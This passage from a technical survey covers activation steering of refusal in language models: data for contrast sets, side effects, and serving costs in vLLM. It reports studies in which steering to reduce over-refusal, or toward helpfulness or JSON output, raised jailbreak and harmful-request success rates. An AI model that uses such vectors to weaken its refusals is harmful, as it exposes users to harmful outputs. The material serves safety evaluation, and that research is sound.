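Switching the data source changed Tülu's score by as much as 0.26, while using the whole pool instead of 256 random examples added only 0.007. Do-Not-Answer may do badly because its two groups are too alike. Both consist largely of sensitive questions, sorted by whether GPT-4 had answered them, so comparing them gives little information about harm. For example, the "refused" group includes a question about whether the assistant can love or hate someone, and the "answered" group includes one about why all politicians are corrupt.

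These results are not evidence that a model's own training data works better than other data. On Tülu, the three sources from its training mixture average 0.957 and the others 0.891, a gap of 0.066. The gap between the same two groups was larger, at 0.090, on the control model, Llama 3.1 8B, which is not known to have had any of these datasets in its safety training. Do-Not-Answer also accounts for most of the gap on Tülu, which falls to 0.012 without it. WildGuardMix seems to be a good source for both models, whether or not they trained on it.

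### When selecting examples makes the direction worse

Few developers publish their training data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify it with membership inference. These tests estimate whether a model has trained on an example, often from how probable the model finds the text. The researchers describe the expected benefit with a formula. Suppose a share π of a mixed pool comes from the training data, and the activations of the other examples differ from it by μ on average. The bias in the pool's mean is

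(1 − π)μ

If the test selects a share t of the training examples and a share f of the others, the bias among the selected examples is

(1 − π)f / [πt + (1 − π)f] × μ

With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the bias falls from 0.5μ to 0.11μ, or 22.2% of its original size. Neither expression includes sample size, so a larger pool with the same composition has the same bias.

On Tülu, vectors from the 128 highest-ranked examples per group scored 0.974 to 0.979, slightly above the average of 0.966 for random draws. Selection failed on Llama, where vectors from the highest-ranked examples scored 0.489 to 0.885, compared with 0.943 for random draws. Vectors from the lowest-ranked examples scored 0.915 to 0.937, better than those from the highest-ranked.

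The formula assumes that selection doesn't change the average activation of either component of the pool, but the researchers found that it did. In the worst case, WildJailbreak supplied 74 of the 128 answered examples and 29 of the refused ones, while CoCoNot supplied 5 answered and 41 refused, so the resulting vector partly represented the difference between the two datasets. An operator who combines several sources can reduce this risk by taking equal numbers of refused and answered examples from each.

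The score may also exaggerate how much the choice of examples matters to an operator who only wants more refusal. In the selection experiment on Tülu, every vector could make the model refuse almost all the harmless prompts. Nearly all the variation therefore came from the half of the score based on harmful prompts, which measures how well the reversed direction weakens refusal.

Tests of ShiftDC give more direct evidence about defence. Its harmful examples come from MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests with images. Wei and colleagues tested it on LLaVA 1.5 7B with computer-generated pictures, and it cut the attack success rate on that benchmark from 80.6% to 44.3%. On HADES, another benchmark, the rate fell only from 77.3% to 67.2%. The contrast was weaker on a second model, ShareGPT4V 7B, where ShiftDC also worked fairly well on HADES. JRS-Rem used 100 examples, all from HADES,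 compared with ShiftDC's 320, and still cut the rate on MM-SafetyBench to 12.6% on LLaVA. The examples alone can't explain this result, because the two methods change the activations differently, but it shows that a method using 100 labels can work better than one using 320.

### Behaviours that a better sample cannot fix

Some steering vectors work on average but fail on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering can have no effect on a prompt, or the opposite of the intended effect, and that some behaviours hardly respond to it. Their vectors also worked less well on prompts that differed from those used to compute them.

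In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) investigated why steering can be unreliable, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, all tested on Llama 2 7B Chat. Each question provides a pair of activations, one for the answer that shows the behaviour and one for the answer that doesn't. Steering was more reliable when the differences within these pairs pointed the same way, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector.

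A small example shows why agreement matters. If two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32. Thousands more pairs like these would make the estimate of the average more precise, but the average would still match each pair poorly. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple for some behaviours. Rewriting the prompts did not solve the problem either. Vectors from seven kinds of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

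These were multiple-choice tests, and refusal responds to steering better than many behaviours. Still, an operator can run Braun's check on a refusal contrast set before steering, because the check needs no extra labels. The operator should also count the prompts on which steering reduces refusal, because an average can hide them.

Labels are also of little use if the model doesn't treat the two groups differently. ShiftDC's contrast set leaves out five of the 13 MM-SafetyBench scenarios: political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health consultations and government decisions. Under the benchmark, the correct response in these cases is a refusal or a disclaimer, but the models usually answer even without an image, so there is no clear refusal in their activations to restore. ShiftDC reduced LLaVA's attack success rate from 70.3% to 6.4% on illegal-activity requests shown as text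 in an image, but the rate stayed above 90% on legal, financial, health and government questions.

CAST avoids this problem because its topic labels do not depend on which questions the model already refuses, so it could make Llama 3.1 8B refuse legal and health questions.

### Labels from rules and models

People label few of these examples by hand. Bodin and colleagues labelled theirs by applying a simple rule to recorded responses. An example counted as refused if its response opened with a refusal, and as answered if the first 300 characters contained no refusal or evasion. They discarded the rest.

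A direction can tolerate many labelling errors if they are random. If a share e of each group has the wrong label, the expected difference in means becomes

(1 − 2e)r

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the vector is 20% shorter but points the same way, and the operator can compensate by increasing the steering strength. Systematic errors do more damage because they change the vector's direction. If a labelling model marks every question about medicines as harmful, the direction will partly represent medicine, and adding more data labelled the same way won't correct it.

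Errors matter more in test labels. If 5 of 100 supposedly harmless test prompts are harmful, a model that correctly refuses those 5 and answers the rest will appear to have an over-refusal rate of 5%. Labels on responses cause similar problems. Bodin and colleagues labelled 28,400 responses to harmless requests in two ways. Gemma 2 27B, used as a judge, counted 46.3% as refusals, while a search for explicit refusal phrases counted 34.4%. On harmful requests, the judge agreed with a standard classifier in 94.9% of cases.

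Recorded responses may also come from a model other than the one being steered. In two groups of 128 WildGuardMix prompts labelled as refused, Tülu itself refused 91% and 80%. This mismatch matters little if the aim is to represent the kind of request that a model should refuse, but it matters more for methods such as JRS-Rem, which depend on what the steered model does.

Language models can write the prompts as well as label them, as in CAST. Lee and colleagues applied only basic quality checks to their machine-written training data but read every item in their test sets. This seems sensible, because a wrong label does much more harm in a test set than in training data. Machine-written prompts don't always improve results, though. SafeSteer's vectors were no better with harmless questions written by GPT-4 than with ordinary instructions.

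Steering can also produce training data. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used it to generate examples of four unwanted behaviours: toxicity, hallucination, sycophancy and answers unfaithful to a source text. They trained classifiers to detect each behaviour, using the steered responses in place of the original examples. For each behaviour, they computed the vectors from 128 pairs (256 examples) and tuned them on 200 further examples, so tuning used 44% of the 456 labels.

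On three of the four behaviours, the best steered data produced a better classifier than data from prompting the model, but only 41 of the 136 configurations beat prompting. Stronger steering made the behaviour clearer in the responses but the responses less varied, and the most useful data came from moderate strengths. Deshpande and colleagues suggest choosing settings by combining scores for success, coherence and diversity. A similar approach might supply examples for a gate that monitors answers, but their experiments did not test this. A gate trained on such data might learn to recognise steered text instead of harmful text.

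### The cost of a changing policy

CAST's experiments with five topics can help estimate how much data a detailed policy needs. Lee and colleagues used 700 training prompts and 500 test prompts for each topic, plus the same numbers of ordinary instructions. To compute one topic's condition vector, they compared its 700 training prompts, repeated five times to balance the groups, with the 3,500 training prompts from the other four topics and the ordinary instructions.

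A policy with ten categories would therefore need 7,000 training prompts, plus 700 ordinary ones if the operator follows the same recipe. If the operator runs three models, all three can use the same prompts, because the labels describe topics and not responses. The vectors and thresholds don't transfer, so the operator has to compute three refusal vectors and 30 condition vectors, and run 30 threshold searches. If each search takes an hour, the searches take 30 hours of mostly unattended computing. Testing at the same scale, with 500 prompts per category, adds 5,000 prompts. A person who reads each one for ten seconds needs about 14 hours.

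Replacing one of the models requires ten new vectors, ten searches and a new refusal vector, but no new topic labels. A method that sorts prompts by the model's responses would also need the new model to answer every prompt and a judge to label the answers.

Adding an eleventh category takes 700 more training prompts, three vectors and three searches. The gates for the ten existing categories might also open for the new topic, because their contrast sets contain no examples of it. Following the original recipe exactly would mean recomputing all 33 vectors and thresholds. The existing prompts can be reused, so this would mostly add computing time.

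Moving a boundary within a category is harder. Suppose a company that blocks all legal questions decides to allow general information about the law but not advice on a user's own case. The existing 700 legal prompts now fall into two groups that share most of their vocabulary. Somebody who understands the policy has to sort them, or write instructions for a model to do so, and then check the borderline cases. Fewer than 700 prompts may be enough, based on the saturation results, but those results come from broader distinctions than this one.

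### Is "data-hungry" a fair description?

Computing a refusal direction usually takes only a few hundred labelled prompts, and an operator can often take the labels from existing collections. AlphaSteer uses roughly 16,000 prompts, but most of them need only the label "harmless", which ordinary instruction datasets supply with almost no extra work.

It is less clear whether steering needs less data than ordinary safety training, because steering builds on refusals that safety training has already taught, and comparisons with fine-tuning and DPO on equal amounts of data give opposite results.

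As the critics say, these methods depend on annotation, if only for tuning and testing. A company with its own detailed policy would probably spend the most on deciding borderline cases and building reliable tests, and it would need to do much of that for ordinary safety training too.

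## What else changes when refusal is steered

Steering with a refusal vector also changes other behaviour, and vectors computed for other purposes can change refusal. Researchers call this entanglement. The opposite property is specificity, which means changing only the intended behaviour. Most steering papers test specificity with one or two general benchmarks, which can miss serious damage.

### Overlapping directions

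Suppose a model shows a behaviour more strongly the further an activation lies along a direction w. Adding λv to the activation then changes that behaviour by

λ(w·v)

The change is zero only if v and w are at right angles. Directions for related behaviours usually overlap, so a vector meant to change one behaviour also changes the others.

On this account, similar vectors should have similar side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested this with 67 behaviours on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and a separate model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the possible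 side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007 points.

Similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. Some researchers check whether a vector is safe by measuring its cosine similarity to the refusal direction, but that similarity showed no positive correlation with the vector's actual effect on refusal. One problem is that two vectors have the same similarity whichever one is used for steering, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which one is used. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

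A small example shows how this can happen. Let the directions for behaviours A and B be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the later layers multiply any change in the activation by

J = [ 1 −0.5 ; 0.5 1 ]

Steering towards A produces the change (1, 0.5), so B rises by 0.5. Steering towards B produces (−0.5, 1), so A falls by 0.5. The two vectors are at right angles, and a similarity check would show no overlap. In a real model, J also varies with the prompt and the steering strength, because the later layers are not linear.

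### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt showed with two experiments how far this non-linearity can go. In the first, a single vector, optimised by gradient descent, steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steer towards a different task, but their sum steers towards an unrelated third task. These results contradict the common assumptions that more of a direction means more of the same concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts.

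Simple components are enough to produce the first effect. Let s be the distance moved along a vector, and let ReLU(z) be z when z is positive and zero otherwise. The combination

f(s) = ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

equals 1 at s = 2 and is zero below 1 and above 3. A second combination, shifted by 4, responds only between 5 and 7. If the two promote different words, the same vector has one effect at strength 2 and another at strength 6. A model's MLPs contain many thousands of units with similar bends, which an optimiser could exploit.

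Critics may object that vectors optimised for this purpose are unnatural. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is odd too, and invites critics to define naturalness formally. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may behave linearly. The experiments prove that the optimised vectors exist, but not that ordinary refusal vectors behave like them.

Other evidence suggests that ordinary vectors have fairly predictable effects over a limited range. Ong and colleagues found that side effects grew almost in proportion to steering strength, within the range that kept the text coherent. Linear steering is also useful in practice. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra made a small model, Qwen3.5 0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) showed that the edit amounts to adding a fixed direction to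 the activation, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. AlphaSteer's intervention has the same form.

Successful steering does not prove that a vector represents the concept it is named after. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla computed vectors for 950 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and broke them down into SAE features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This may be partly because SAEs can fail to learn a feature for a concept.

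The practical risk for an operator is steering at strengths beyond those tested. In the COSMIC experiments, for example, a larger λ made Gemma 2 9B less safe.

### Less over-refusal, less resistance to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, so a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests still refuses harmful ones. Robust specificity means that it keeps this related behaviour even under unusual conditions, such as a jailbreak. They reviewed twelve earlier papers on steering methods and benchmarks and found none that tested robust specificity.

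They applied five methods for reducing over-refusal to four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training and 100 validation examples. The methods were a difference in means, the weights of a linear classifier, two kinds of trained vector, and partial orthogonalisation, Wang and colleagues' method for removing false refusal while leaving true refusal alone. To help the other four methods preserve true refusal too, they added harmful requests paired with refusals to the training examples. They tested robustness by combining 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreaks.

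The table shows results for two of the methods. A classifier judged whether answers to the harmful requests were safe.

| Model and method | OR-Bench-Hard answered (harmless) | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, partial orthogonalisation | 43% → 100% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
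| Qwen2.5 7B, difference in means | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, partial orthogonalisation | 52% → 87% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, difference in means | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, partial orthogonalisation | 64% → 92% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference in means | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B, partial orthogonalisation | 35% → 55% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

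Resistance to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for all 20 combinations of model and method, even though partial orthogonalisation did clearly well on the measures in the first two columns. Fluency and scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly held up. The main exception was one of the trained vectors, which cut Qwen's MMLU accuracy by 29 points.

Goyal and Daumé plotted Qwen's activations and found that jailbreaks had moved harmful requests close to the harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore affects disguised harmful requests too. Partial orthogonalisation does not change an activation's position along the true-refusal direction, so its result probably means that the model's resistance to jailbreaks depends partly on the component the method removes, which represents whether a prompt sounds dangerous.

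Steering models to rely more on a supplied text than on their own knowledge produced the same pattern. The models did rely more on the text, and they still answered well when given none, but irrelevant passages misled them more often.

These experiments reduced refusal, so they don't show that strengthening it has the same side effects. They matter most for an operator correcting over-refusal in a model that already refuses harmful requests well.

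### Vectors for harmless purposes

A vector computed without safety in mind can still weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who steers a model to be more useful and keeps the vector hidden from users. The paper tests two goals on three models: fewer refusals of harmless requests, and more answers in valid JSON, a standard data format.

Both kinds of steering achieved their goals but also made the models comply with more harmful requests. On Llama 3 8B, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 2% to 0%, while the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose from 2% to 38.5%. The model rarely refused harmless prompts to begin with, so the developer would have gained very little. Steering Llama 2 7B towards JSON raised valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate from 0% to 11.5%, even though formatting has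 no obvious connection to safety. Both kinds of steering also made automated jailbreaks more successful.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens of the answer. Refusals usually begin there, and a model that starts with something else tends to continue that way. This explains how a formatting vector can interfere with refusal even if it carries no information about harm.

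Side effects can also make a model safer. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a technique that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. After fine-tuning on examples of hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 61.0% of requests in the HarmBench test. With the strongest steering during training, the rate was 22.0%, although the model still hallucinated in 94.6% of cases. On Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while hallucination fell only to 77.3%.

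The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had itself damaged the models' safety. By comparison, Llama gave harmful answers only 8.2% of the time after fine-tuning on sycophancy data. The vector may therefore have prevented some of this damage, and need not contain refusal itself. Each result comes from a single training run.

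### Entanglement across seven areas of safety

The COSMIC team has also built a broader benchmark. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, collected 17 datasets covering harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each experiment targeted harmfulness, hallucination or bias, and they then measured the change in all the other areas:

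entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

Squaring gives more weight to large changes, but averaging can still hide them. If one of 16 datasets changes by 20 points and the others don't change, entanglement is only 5 points. The measure also counts improvements and losses alike, so an operator needs the separate scores too.

The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattery and attempts to prolong a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case, so a standard reasoning benchmark would have missed most of the side effects. Some effects differed between models. For example, steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

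The harmfulness experiments steered models towards answering harmful requests. An operator who strengthens refusal should also expect other behaviours to change, but can't assume that every effect seen in these experiments will reverse.

### How far gates and constraints help

The most common way to limit side effects is gating, which applies the steering vector only to selected prompts. If CAST's gate stays shut, the model runs unchanged, so steering has no side effects on that prompt. If the gate opens correctly, the model refuses, so it hardly matters whether the vector would also have made it worse at mathematics. Gating therefore suits methods that strengthen refusal. It helps less when the goal is to reduce hallucination or bias, because the model still has to give a good answer while it is being steered.

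Siu and colleagues tested this by comparing three settings. In the standard one, they rejected directions that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Removing this check often made steering more effective, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. Replacing the check with a CAST-style gate kept the full effect on harmfulness in all three models and brought entanglement back close to the standard level.

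The gate did not remove the problem. When it controlled steering against hallucination, Llama became partly jailbroken and more biased. The gate also worked badly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set its threshold and so opened it too often. A low average rate of false alarms does not rule out large losses on one subject. If a gate opens for 2% of ordinary prompts and steering lowers scores by 20 points whenever it is on, the average loss is only 0.4 points, but all those prompts could come from users asking about the same subject.

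Constrained steering has also had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues computed a vector from a mixture of harmless and harmful prompts to preserve refusal while making the model more helpful. In preliminary tests, this reduced the loss of safety while keeping the gain in helpfulness. Goyal and Daumé's results are less encouraging. All the methods in their table had a safeguard of this kind, but the steered models still became less resistant to jailbreaks.

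An operator can also include jailbreaks in the fitting data, as AlphaSteer does. Goyal and Daumé accept this as a natural remedy but warn that it may fail against new attacks. AdaSteer improved jailbreak resistance and reduced over-refusal on Llama, which suggests that varying the steering strength with the prompt can avoid the trade-off.

### When multiple-choice tests miss the damage

Si and colleagues tested eight training-free methods on four models and measured safety, truthfulness, bias and general ability separately. One method was difference-in-means steering, which they tried with a refusal vector. The table compares written answers on MT-Bench, which a judge scores out of ten, with multiple-choice answers on MMLU.

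| Model | Harmful requests refused | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67.5% → 75.0% | 8.2 → 5.6 | 55.6% → 55.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.5% → 98.5% | 7.0 → 5.2 | 23.7% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.5% → 85.5% | 7.5 → 6.8 | 45.4% → 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.0% → 84.0% | 9.0 → 8.6 | 63.8% → 63.8% |

The vector made written answers worse on every model, and it even reduced refusal on both Llama 3.1 models. Si and colleagues took the layer and strength from earlier work, so tuning them carefully might have given better results. The vector did cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak on Mistral from 76.0% to 10.5%.

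A second vector, aimed at sycophancy, damaged writing more, lowering Mistral's MT-Bench score to 1.7. Yet on each of the four models, the two vectors gave exactly the same MMLU score. The most likely explanation is that neither affected the token used to determine the answer. An operator should check that an intervention is active during a benchmark, because otherwise the benchmark can't measure the damage.

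Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage when the intervention is active. A method designed to reduce bias raised Llama 3.1 70B's MMLU score from 63.8% to 72.2%, while its score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, fell from 9.0 to 1.8. Choosing between four options needs only one good prediction, whereas a written answer needs hundreds, each depending on the ones before it. Simko and colleagues found a similar gap in a model retrained with RepBend. Written tests alone aren't enough either, because some safety prompts raised MT-Bench scores and lowered MMLU scores.

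Safety scores also become misleading when a model breaks down. On Llama 3.1 8B, the bias method produced an attack success rate of 99%, but Si and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. The model's MT-Bench score had fallen to 1.0, so many of those answers were probably nonsense.

Si and colleagues also combined methods on Llama 2 7B to see whether one could make up for another's weaknesses. None of the eight combinations improved safety, truthfulness and bias together without side effects.

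### Predicting side effects in advance

Testing every behaviour took about 128,000 answers per model, so Ong and colleagues also looked for a way to predict side effects without steering. They trained a probe for each behaviour on a later layer and used ordinary text to learn how changes pass from the steered layer to that one. To forecast a side effect, they applied this map to the vector and read the result with the probe, much like multiplying by J in the earlier example. For the side effects that the method flagged as large, it correctly predicted an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. This is accurate enough to help decide what to test first, but not to replace the test.

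Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked a similar question about individual SAE features. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistent a feature's effect on the output is across texts. Collateral spread is how many other features in a later layer also change, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan then used a regression to try to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.45 for one measure of stability and 0.63 for one measure of collateral spread, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

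Duan then used the predictions to choose features that the regression had not seen. On Llama, the 25 features predicted to be cleanest had 26% less collateral spread than the 25 predicted to be worst (0.209 against 0.281), but were not reliably more stable. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the chosen features did better on both measures. On Gemma 2 2B, the benefit was slight. The most useful property differed between models, so for each new model an operator would have to steer with a few hundred features and then fit the regression to the results.

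This method could shorten the search O'Brien and colleagues carried out on Phi-3 Mini, where clamping a refusal feature badly damaged general ability. But Duan measured changes in other features, not in behaviour, and steering a feature that has little effect on other features might still cause over-refusal.

### Designing the test

The simplest safeguard is to run the same prompts with and without steering and count the changes in each direction. Suppose that among 500 harmless prompts, steering makes the model refuse 30 that it used to answer and answer 20 that it used to refuse. Over-refusal has risen by only 2 percentage points, but the outcome has changed for 50 prompts. If b and c are the two counts and n is the number of prompts, the difference and its approximate standard error are

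(b − c)/n and √(b + c)/n

Here they are 2.0 and 1.4 percentage points, so the increase could easily be chance. The operator should still read the 50 changed answers, because they may all be about one subject.

Tests of general ability should include written tasks as well as multiple choice, with some long answers and subjects unrelated to safety. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also recommends measuring perplexity on good text, which shows how well the steered model still predicts ordinary writing. This takes little compute and can reveal broad damage early.

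Tests of over-refusal should include harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones in layout as well as vocabulary, as *PatchBench* does. To test resistance to attack, the operator needs types of jailbreak that were not used to choose the vector, threshold or strength.

One safety benchmark isn't enough to judge the effect of steering, because results can differ between benchmarks. When Tang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 14B with a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning, its attack success rate on HarmBench was 48% both before and after. Its score on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful answers, fell from 67% to 61%, which is an improvement. But it complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, up from 42%.

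The tests should also measure what the model does rather than what it says about itself. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while models answered questionnaires about risk and while they performed risky tasks, and found that largely separate directions controlled the answers and the behavior. By analogy, a steered model's description of its own refusal policy may not reliably predict what it will refuse.

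Finally, the operator should test the full configuration that users will get. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The setting matters too, because *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) found that a strength chosen in single-turn chat can be badly wrong when the same model works as an agent, using tools over many steps.

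## Running the intervention in a deployed system

A public service runs one model for many users at once, on software designed to produce as many tokens per second as possible. Some of that software's shortcuts conflict with steering. Tools from 2025 and 2026 have removed much of the resulting slowdown, but an operator still has to redo part of the work when the policy, the model or the kind of input changes.

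### One request, from arrival to answer

Suppose a user sends a question to a chat service that runs Llama 3.1 8B. The application puts its system prompt before the question, adds the chat template and converts the text into tokens. A serving engine, such as the open-source vLLM, then batches the request with others from different users.

The engine first runs all the prompt's tokens through the model, a stage called prefill. At each layer, the attention step computes two vectors per token, a key and a value, which the engine stores in the key-value cache for processing later tokens. It then generates the answer one token at a time, running only the newest token through the layers and reading the earlier tokens' keys and values from the cache.

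A gate such as CAST's reads the activations at an early layer during prefill. If the gate opens, the engine adds the refusal vector at later layers, then again for every token of the answer. A separate filter may check the finished text before the user sees it.

Only someone who controls the inference engine can make this addition, so customers of a closed model can't steer it unless the provider offers steering as a setting. The provider then has to restrict which strengths customers can choose, because some would weaken refusal.

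### The arithmetic is cheap

Adding a stored vector λr takes 4,096 additions per token at each steered layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Running the whole model takes about 16 billion operations per token, roughly two for each parameter. By this count, steering one layer increases the computation by less than a millionth.

AlphaSteer multiplies an activation x by a matrix Δ that reduces to rwᵀ, so the engine can compute the single number w·x and then add that multiple of r. With activations 4,096 numbers wide, this takes about 16,000 operations and two stored vectors, and the number of operations is again proportional to the width. Using the full matrix would take 4,096², or 16.8 million, multiplications and about as many additions, and these counts grow with the square of the width. The matrix would also take up 34 megabytes per steered layer at 16 bits per number and add nearly 8% to that layer's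 parameters.

### Batches and recorded GPU operations

At every step, vLLM forms a new batch from the active requests, mixing prompts it is reading with answers it is writing. It stacks their activations in one table with a row for each token. If customers have different policies, row i needs its own intervention:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + mᵢλᵢrᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if steering is on for that request and 0 if it is off, and λᵢ and rᵢ are the request's steering strength and vector. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) stores these on-off values as one bit for each combination of request and intervention. The engine updates the bits at every step, and each intervention reads them to find the rows it should change.

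CUDA graphs cause a harder problem. To save time, vLLM records its sequence of GPU operations once and replays the recording without waiting for the CPU to issue each one. The recording fixes the size and memory address of every array. An ordinary steering hook is Python code that runs between layers, so the engine can't use the recording and has to launch each operation separately. With NNsight and TransformerLens, two research libraries that work this way, steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the average time between tokens by 154% and 443%, respectively. OrigaMI puts the steering addition inside the recording, and the increase was 1.2%.

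### Cached prefixes

Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. With prefix caching, an engine can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them across those requests. Steering after layer 12 changes the inputs to later layers, which changes their keys and values. A prefix cached without steering is therefore wrong for a method that steers every prompt token, such as the one Arditi and colleagues use.

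An inference engine may reuse a cached prefix even when the new request uses a different steering vector. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Customize prefix caching*, the cache is designed around token IDs. Two requests with the same text have the same IDs, even if their vectors differ. OrigaMI does not yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix.

An operator can avoid the conflict by steering only the tokens that follow the shared text. The engine can also keep a separate copy of the prefix for each steering setting. For a 2,000-token system prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, each copy needs up to 262 megabytes of memory at 16 bits per number, so a hundred customers who share that prompt but use different vectors could need 26 gigabytes.

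### Measured speed

Plain vLLM offers no way to modify activations, so several teams have extended it. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) wraps the model's layers so that vLLM can steer them. IBM researchers built a plug-in, and *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes its November version. That version keeps CUDA graphs by default and accepts a different vector, strength and set of layers for each request. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports timings for an earlier version. *DIAL* (2026) uses a small trained network, called an adapter, to compute the change to each activation.

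| Source | Model | Intervention | Cost compared with unsteered vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | All layers, batches of long answers | 6.5% fewer tokens per second |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | All layers, one short answer at a time | 21% fewer tokens per second |
| Blum and colleagues | Four models, 8 to 123 billion parameters | Nine interventions, tested separately | 1.8% fewer tokens per second on average |
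| Blum and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Six interventions at once | 9.7% fewer tokens per second |
| Ko and Chen | Phi-3 Mini | Steering for instruction following | Run time within 2% |
| *DIAL* | Gemma 2 9B | Adapter at one layer | 1–4% fewer tokens per second |

The teams used different hardware, so we can't use these results to rank the tools, but they show that steering can now run on a fast inference engine. In Ko and Chen's test, the same steering took 25.1 seconds with the Hugging Face Transformers library and about 2.7 seconds with vLLM Hook.

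These tests measured only speed. Xu and colleagues used vectors of zeros, and Blum and colleagues fixed the length of the answers. In a real service, a short refusal would use less computation than a full answer, but the longer refusals that ALTSTEER encourages would reduce the difference.

More elaborate interventions can still be slow. EasySteer's fastest mode can't run the kind of conditional steering CAST uses, and Blum and colleagues report that EasySteer's more general mode cuts throughput by up to 39%. Running a sparse autoencoder on one layer raised the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and running them on five layers raised it by 13.5% to 42.8%. Part of the slowdown came from the autoencoders taking up memory that the engine could have used to serve more requests.

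Very large models need several GPUs, each holding part of every layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a steering method for this setup that needs no extra pass through the model and can still reuse the key-value cache.

If the engine supports it, an operator can turn an intervention on or off while the service keeps running. OrigaMI does this in microseconds. Restarting vLLM to make the same change took 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, and the restart discards the answers in progress.

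### What the operator has to redo

The table compares gated steering with three alternatives. The adapter in the last column is a LoRA update that the operator keeps separate from the main weights.

| Change | Gated steering | System prompt | Separate classifier | Fine-tuned adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | New gate; same refusal vector | Edit the text | Edit the written policy or retrain | New examples and training |
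| New model | New vectors, layers, thresholds and strengths; same labelled prompts | Usually the same text | No change | New training; same examples, if still suitable |
| New customer with an existing policy | Choose the vectors for each request | Choose the text for each request | Choose the rules for each request | Choose the adapter for each request |

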